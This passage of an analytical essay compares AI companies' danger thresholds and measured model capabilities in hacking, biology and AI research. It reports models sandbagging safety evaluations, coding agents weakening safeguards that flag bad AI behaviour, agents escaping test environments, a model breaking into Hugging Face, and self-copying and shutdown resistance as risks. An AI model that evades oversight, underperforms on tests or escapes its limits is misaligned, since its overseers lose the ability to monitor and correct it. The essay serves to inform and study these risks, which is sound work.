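Repeated attempts also raise the risk, since a 1.6% chance of success per attempt becomes a 79% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. A hacker may be able to try 100 times easily, but someone who needs rare materials for every attempt cannot, and each failure increases the chance of getting caught. The stages are not independent in practice either, because one misunderstanding can ruin several of them, so multiplying their probabilities is useful for reasoning about the risk but not for forecasting attacks.

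### What the three companies count as dangerous

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its present version, 3.4, in July. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025 and has two levels: "High", at which a model needs safeguards before release, and "Critical", at which it needs them even during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its version of September 2025, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Paraphrased, the thresholds for the three most discussed dangers are:

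| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Significant help for people with basic technical training; separately, a substitute for the scarce experts needed for novel weapons | High: meaningful help for novices with known threats. Critical: help for experts with highly dangerous new ones, or completing the whole process without people | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add severe harm |
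| Hacking | No separate threshold | High: automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws. Critical: doing this for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carrying out novel attacks from a general goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe harm |
| Automated AI research | Replacing all its research staff at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | Substantially faster AI progress, or fully automating any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

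The companies' lower thresholds for weapons are fairly similar. All of them depend on how much a model adds to what people could do without it. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, and for novel weapons Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best models of 2023. The fixed dates matter because, if each model were compared only with the one before, many small increases could add up to a great deal of help without any single model crossing the threshold.

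Anthropic and OpenAI use similar phrases for the acceleration of AI research but mean very different speeds. In Anthropic's example, a year of normal progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in training resources. A year at double that pace would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase, and a year at five times the pace to about a 59,000-fold increase. A company could therefore reach Anthropic's threshold for acceleration long before it reached OpenAI's, although OpenAI would also treat a superhuman research agent as Critical before any such acceleration appeared.

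Anthropic has another threshold for AI systems that organisations rely on heavily and give access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. This threshold depends on use as well as capability, so a model could cross it without becoming more capable if organisations gave it more access.

Crossing a threshold also has different consequences at different companies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. It does promise to delay as needed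 if it clearly leads in developing a model that can automate AI research and it cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

GovAI calls these voluntary policies a foundation for the EU Act and for laws in California and New York. The law has also influenced companies, since OpenAI now has a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains that the company's own policy, unlike the compliance document, does not depend on legal thresholds for computation.

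### How much judgement the thresholds need

People who disagree about AGI can still agree on whether a program has broken into a computer, so that question is easier to settle than whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

But a threshold is broader than any one test. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking requires a model to exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems, or to carry out novel attacks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded from benchmarks and expert assessments that Astra was its first model to reach this level. The expert assessments it described involved a browser and an operating system. The framework sets no number for "many", so OpenAI had to judge whether this was enough. It chose the stricter classification, which was safer if it was wrong, but it also decided for itself that its new safeguards were good enough for release.

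The 2025 framework gave little guidance on that second decision. For a Critical model, it required OpenAI to halt development until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not describe those safeguards. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised this gap in 2025, as well as the limited detail about the tests. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building.

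Constantin also describes a more basic weakness in rules that apply safeguards once a model is dangerous, which is that the developer may find out too late. Before Astra's release, another OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models above a certain general level of capability, whether or not a particular dangerous ability has been found.

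Anthropic acknowledges that applying its policy involves judgement, because it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that a system is safe, and concedes that they may have very different ideas of what a good argument is. This is more honest than setting a precise pass mark that nobody can justify, but it makes the thresholds harder for outsiders to enforce. Anthropic recommends that third parties eventually decide which arguments are adequate.

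Models could also mislead their testers. OpenAI calls it "sandbagging" when a model performs worse in a safety evaluation than it would in real use. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators who cannot prevent this should assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability, which is again a limit that somebody has to choose.

### What a list can miss

OpenAI puts a danger on its main list only if it meets five criteria. The danger must have a plausible path to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Evaluators must be able to measure the ability that creates the danger. The harm must be severe, must be something people could not already cause with older tools, and must be either immediate or impossible to undo.

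These criteria keep the list short enough to test, but they exclude some dangers for reasons unrelated to their severity. A harm that builds up over ten years and could in theory be reversed at any point fails the last criterion, even if nobody is likely to reverse it. A danger that nobody knows how to measure fails the second criterion. OpenAI keeps a separate list for some of these cases, including a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown.

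The companies' lists differ, which suggests that the facts alone don't determine what belongs on them. In 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with persuasion outside the framework. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation the same year. The four risk areas in OpenAI's (2026) compliance document are manipulation, hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. OpenAI therefore assesses manipulation under the compliance document but not under the Preparedness Framework.

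Some researchers have tried to describe danger without a complete list. Kaj Sotala's 2018 chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, describes "crucial capabilities", which could lead to catastrophe and could appear anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. Sotala stressed that there are many routes to disaster and that one is enough. If each of ten independent routes had a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. A developer who blocked nine of them would still be exposed to the tenth and might not know it existed.

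In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. The definition does not require the system to be general. For example, a vast number of simple machines that copied themselves and consumed some essential resource could be prepotent even if they could not follow a conversation.

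Prepotence covers dangers that nobody has thought of, because it specifies the result without specifying how a system would reach it. For the same reason, no evaluator can test for it directly. The only conclusive test would be to deploy the system and see whether anyone could stop it. A list of abilities is easier to test for, but it can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. Developers can use both, by testing for the dangerous abilities they know about and asking what would stop any very powerful system if they had missed one.

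### Whether generality is itself the danger

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the worst danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He proposes reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence". A self-driving car is autonomous but not general, while a chatbot that only answers questions is general but has little autonomy. In his view, systems with one or two of these properties are far easier to control than systems with all three.

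*What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Aguirre's online book *Keep the Future Human*, reserves "full" AGI for systems that perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at the level of top experts and also learn new skills, a standard no person meets. One of the chapter's examples is a crime syndicate whose AI hacks, impersonates, spies on and blackmails thousands of victims at the same time. Testing each skill separately might not reveal how much harm they could do together.

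The six-stage path shows that this argument is partly right, because breadth is especially dangerous in a system that acts without human help. Working alone, a specialist system that succeeds 99% of the time at five stages but cannot do the sixth would never complete the path. A general system that succeeds 70% of the time at every stage would complete it 12% of the time, and might find another path if someone blocked this one.

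A human accomplice changes the order. If a person can carry out the specialist's missing stage 90% of the time, the pair completes the path 86% of the time. A narrow system can therefore be the greater danger in deliberate misuse, and rules that cover only general systems would miss it. Aguirre's approach addresses the risk of losing control of AI better than the risk of people using AI as a weapon.

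Generality is also hard to define. Aguirre's table lists GPT-4 and MuZero together as general-purpose AI, although a trained MuZero network would not meet the EU's definition. Regulating generality directly requires a definition, which thresholds for separate dangers were meant to make unnecessary. Jakub Pachocki's proposed limits on pretraining loss would not need one either, but they can miss what later training adds.

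Asking whether a system is dangerous is clearer than asking whether it is AGI, but how much clearer depends on the danger. The question is clearest for hacking, where testers can attack real software in a closed environment and see whether they get in. For biological weapons, the steps to harm are fairly definite, but no responsible tester would complete them, so the evidence has to be indirect. Much of the advantage disappears for automated AI research, because a system that could replace every researcher and engineer at Anthropic would have to plan long projects, invent methods, judge results and work with colleagues, and many people would call it AGI. The alternative test, a doubling in the pace of progress, avoids that argument, but Anthropic has to judge whether the acceleration came from automation or from more staff and computing power.

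## Measured dangerous capabilities: hacking, biology and AI research

Neither GPT-3 nor MuZero could break into a company's network or run a research project. Developers have since trained language models with rewards and given them tools, and some of these systems can do both, at least in part. The evidence is most direct for hacking, least direct for biology and most disputed for AI research.

### Attacks on a practice network

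Testers can measure a model's hacking ability by counting how many steps of an attack it completes on a test network. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, did this in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) with seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. A complete attack on its imitation corporate network took 32 steps. With an allowance of 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The best single run, with a larger allowance, completed 22 steps. The researchers estimated that a human expert would need about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack.

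Raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. This requires more money but no extra skill from the person running the model. In April 2026 the institute tested a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, which completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts. If every step were equally hard and independent of the others, that would correspond to a success rate of about 96% per step.

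The practice network had no defenders watching for intruders, so these results apply best to poorly defended organisations. The models did much worse on a second network that imitated an industrial control system. The best of the original seven models completed fewer than 1.5 of its 7 steps on average, so in early 2026 they were far less capable than the imagined system that could attack nearly any power grid.

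Attacks on real targets have no comparison group, but they involve real defences. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. Some of the passwords in Claude's results did not work, which slowed the attackers down. In summer 2026 an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test, and in September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest danger level for hacking. Tests from spring 2026 therefore understate what the best models could do by the end of that year.

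### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

In biology, researchers study harmless tasks that require some of the same knowledge or skill as an attack. Results depend heavily on whether the task is done on paper or in a laboratory.

In 2025 Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. Those with only ordinary internet resources averaged 25% on the graders' marking scheme, while those who could also use a version of Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63%. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) contains 322 difficult questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists got 22.1% right on questions chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% on the test.

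A randomised trial found little sign that chatbots help novices do well in a laboratory, although these results suggest they might. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports on 153 novices who were assigned either to use language models or to rely on the internet alone for a series of laboratory tasks of the kind used in work with viruses. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without.

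So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a large effect. Even if ten people with language models had finished instead of four, the difference from the five in the other group would not have been statistically significant. The results for individual tasks are more informative. People with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and the pooled data suggest they were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The uncertainty ranged from 0.74 times, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

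The two kinds of result are compatible, because a model can correctly explain what to do when an experiment fails without giving a beginner the manual skill to do it or the experience to notice that something looks wrong. But all of these studies used models from 2025, and better models may help beginners more. The trial also tested novices, so it doesn't show how much a model would help someone who already had the practical skill.

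### Time horizons

METR measures how long a task an AI system can finish, in hours of human work. Its researchers pay skilled people to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long the successful ones take. They run each model on the same tasks and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon. One way to write the curve is

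chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 14.5 hours for 50% success and about one hour for 80%. These two points imply that b is about 0.53, which would give the model a 58% chance of finishing a task that takes a person eight hours and a 37% chance of finishing one that takes forty. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works. A horizon of 14.5 hours at 50% success also doesn't mean that someone could leave the model alone for that long and rely on the result.

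| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | early 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | spring 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | late 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The figures come from two versions of the test. The last figure is lower than the February estimate because that estimate had changed by March, when Cotra (2026) reported it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the test had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person. In January, METR (2026) had warned that the latest models could do nearly every task in the set. It estimated that horizons had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, though the pace has been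 faster in recent years.

Two outside analyses suggest that METR's time horizon trend is more reliable than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. For example, counting people who had tried a task and failed raised them by 28 to 47%. The analysis could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time.

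Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily with task length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

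In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart and reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially. Extrapolating from Claude Opus 4.6 at that rate gives a time horizon of about 60 hours by the time of the update, but the starting value was uncertain by a factor of more than ten.

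Models did less well on the judgement tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at judgement tasks too. METR rated the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

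### AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic

METR measures time horizons on tasks it chose. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published figures on the work their researchers hand to AI systems.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete a research task without human help. In October 2026 they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

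OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegated, which could greatly affect the success rate. For example, if agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and monitoring makes up a tenth of what they receive, their overall success rate is 30%. If researchers learn what the agents are good at and raise the share of monitoring to half, the rate becomes 52% without any improvement in the agents. Better models probably account for much of the rise from 23% to 46%, given how much they improved on other tests over the same months, but the rise does not measure how much the models improved.

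OpenAI's researchers find the agents valuable. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best agents for three months. But in interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

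Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. Anthropic weights the tasks by the time people would spend on them and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the figure would be too high if Claude overrated its contribution. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give outside evaluators access to check such numbers.

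Neither company's percentage measures speed. If Claude took over 26% of the work and people did the other 74% as slowly as before, the whole would go at most 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). A larger increase requires AI to speed up the work that people still lead. It may well do this, since researchers can use Claude to write code, read papers and choose experiments. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real projects. Claude's choice held up against the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026.

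### A doubled pace of progress

Shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, according to *Research group* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Altoona Mirror. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as in an earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that help from AI explained most of the speedup.

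The estimate depends on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, in otherwise steady progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones, which then help even more.) Including the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration look more likely.

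Outsiders cannot check the argument about causes and have to trust METR's judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR also had no company working without AI to use as a comparison, so it had to separate the effect of AI from the effects of new staff, more computing power and better ideas. Its conclusion is still the best available estimate, because METR saw the evidence that was removed.

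Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI research, which includes a doubling of the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra did not work on METR's assessment or see the removed evidence.

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. The argument has three steps:

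1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power. If computing power grows at its old rate, better methods have to provide all of the acceleration. Cotra estimates that they would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (These figures follow if methods had previously supplied between two-thirds and half of all progress.)
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so that with the same computing power, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
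3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. To keep the new pace, the amount of labour has to go on rising, which brings Cotra's estimate for late 2026 to about ten times.

The result depends heavily on the second step. If labour counted for three-quarters of discovery instead of half, improving methods 2.5 times as fast would take about 3.4 times as much labour instead of 6.25 times. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

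Such reports are weak evidence. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools allowed on some and forbidden on others. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed that it had made them about 20% faster. The trial shows that skilled people can misjudge even the direction of the effect. It does not show that AI slows anyone down now, because the tools of early 2025 were far worse than today's.

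If AGI had been eight years away at the old pace of research, it would be four years away if research stayed twice as fast. METR's finding is therefore good evidence that language models trained by reward can lead to AGI by serving as research tools. But the estimate covers well-specified tasks. If AGI also requires something harder to specify, such as learning a job over many months, research on that part may have sped up less.

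The acceleration could also grow. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation, in which faster research keeps producing better researchers, leads to superintelligence within a year. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. A year of data is too little to support such an extrapolation, and discoveries get harder to make. Still, each generation of models may speed up work on the next, so measuring the danger from AI research is more urgent than its lack of direct victims suggests.

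### Is planning the dangerous ingredient?

As originally designed, GPT-3 was a larger step towards these abilities than MuZero, because it already contained knowledge about computers and laboratories that later training could use. It could also have attempted these tests, though its time horizon was nine seconds, whereas MuZero could not read a question about viruses or type a command.

MuZero's main contribution was a method of learning from one's own attempts. Hacking suits this method especially well because success is easy to check and, unlike medicine or business, hacking has a fast and realistic simulator. A practice network runs the same software as a real one, and an agent can fail in it thousands of times without consequences.

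People who see planning as the main danger can point to the hacking results. A 32-step attack requires a system to form a plan, notice when part of it has failed and try something else. Models also got further when they could think for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in 2021, that a system which searches through the consequences of actions can find harmful strategies nobody has shown it.

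OpenAI's experience with its own agents also supports this view. EconoTimes reports that two coding agents inside OpenAI weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI systems. In November 2026 California sued the company over at least 80 incidents in which, according to the state's attorney general, agents escaped from test environments. A system that only answered questions could not have done these things. The agents' goals also matter, since an agent may remove a safeguard because it interferes with an ordinary task.

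But in Anthropic's study of biological weapons, people set the goal, and Claude improved their plans by supplying knowledge, without pursuing any goal of its own. In the Chinese hacking campaign, people chose the targets and Claude used ordinary hacking tools to do most of the remaining work. Someone who worried only about systems with MuZero's kind of planning would have missed both dangers.

Planning seems to matter most for the risk that people will lose control of an AI system, because the system would have to keep pursuing a goal with nobody directing it. For deliberate misuse, a knowledgeable system with good tools can be dangerous even with little planning ability, since the user can do the planning. Reward training has made language models better at long tasks, and they have kept their knowledge from pretraining, so both dangers now apply to the same systems.

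### Do people and institutions set the pace?

These measurements cover what AI systems can do, but the effects on the world might follow much more slowly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but patients would still have to wait years for clinical trials to finish. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes a broader case and compares AI to electricity and the internet.

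They also doubt that the evidence on AI research shows as much as it seems to. They see a "growing chasm" between open-ended work and the tasks in most tests, whose success is easy to verify. When they had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers without hesitation. METR's results on judgement tasks are consistent with this, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by them.

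Cotra's article suggests a reply, though it was not written as one. If METR is right, AI has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic despite having poor judgement, because people can provide the judgement while AI does the rest. An AI company also faces few of the obstacles that slow down a hospital. It does not need a regulator's approval to give its researchers a new model, its staff are eager to use it, and most experiments produce results within days. Institutions may therefore do little to slow the development of more capable systems, even if they greatly slow what happens afterwards.

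Harmful uses also depend less on institutions than beneficial uses do. A hacker does not have to wait for a clinical trial or retrain a workforce, and benefits when a company takes three months to install a software fix. In biology, however, an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and the trial with novices suggests that these remain serious obstacles.

Kapoor and colleagues would probably accept much of this. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and they consider society's ability to withstand harm the most neglected defence. They disagree with Cotra mainly about whether AI can soon take over the open-ended part of research. They plan to repeat their test with newer agents. If expert reviewers accepted the papers those agents wrote, that would be strong evidence against Kapoor and colleagues' view.
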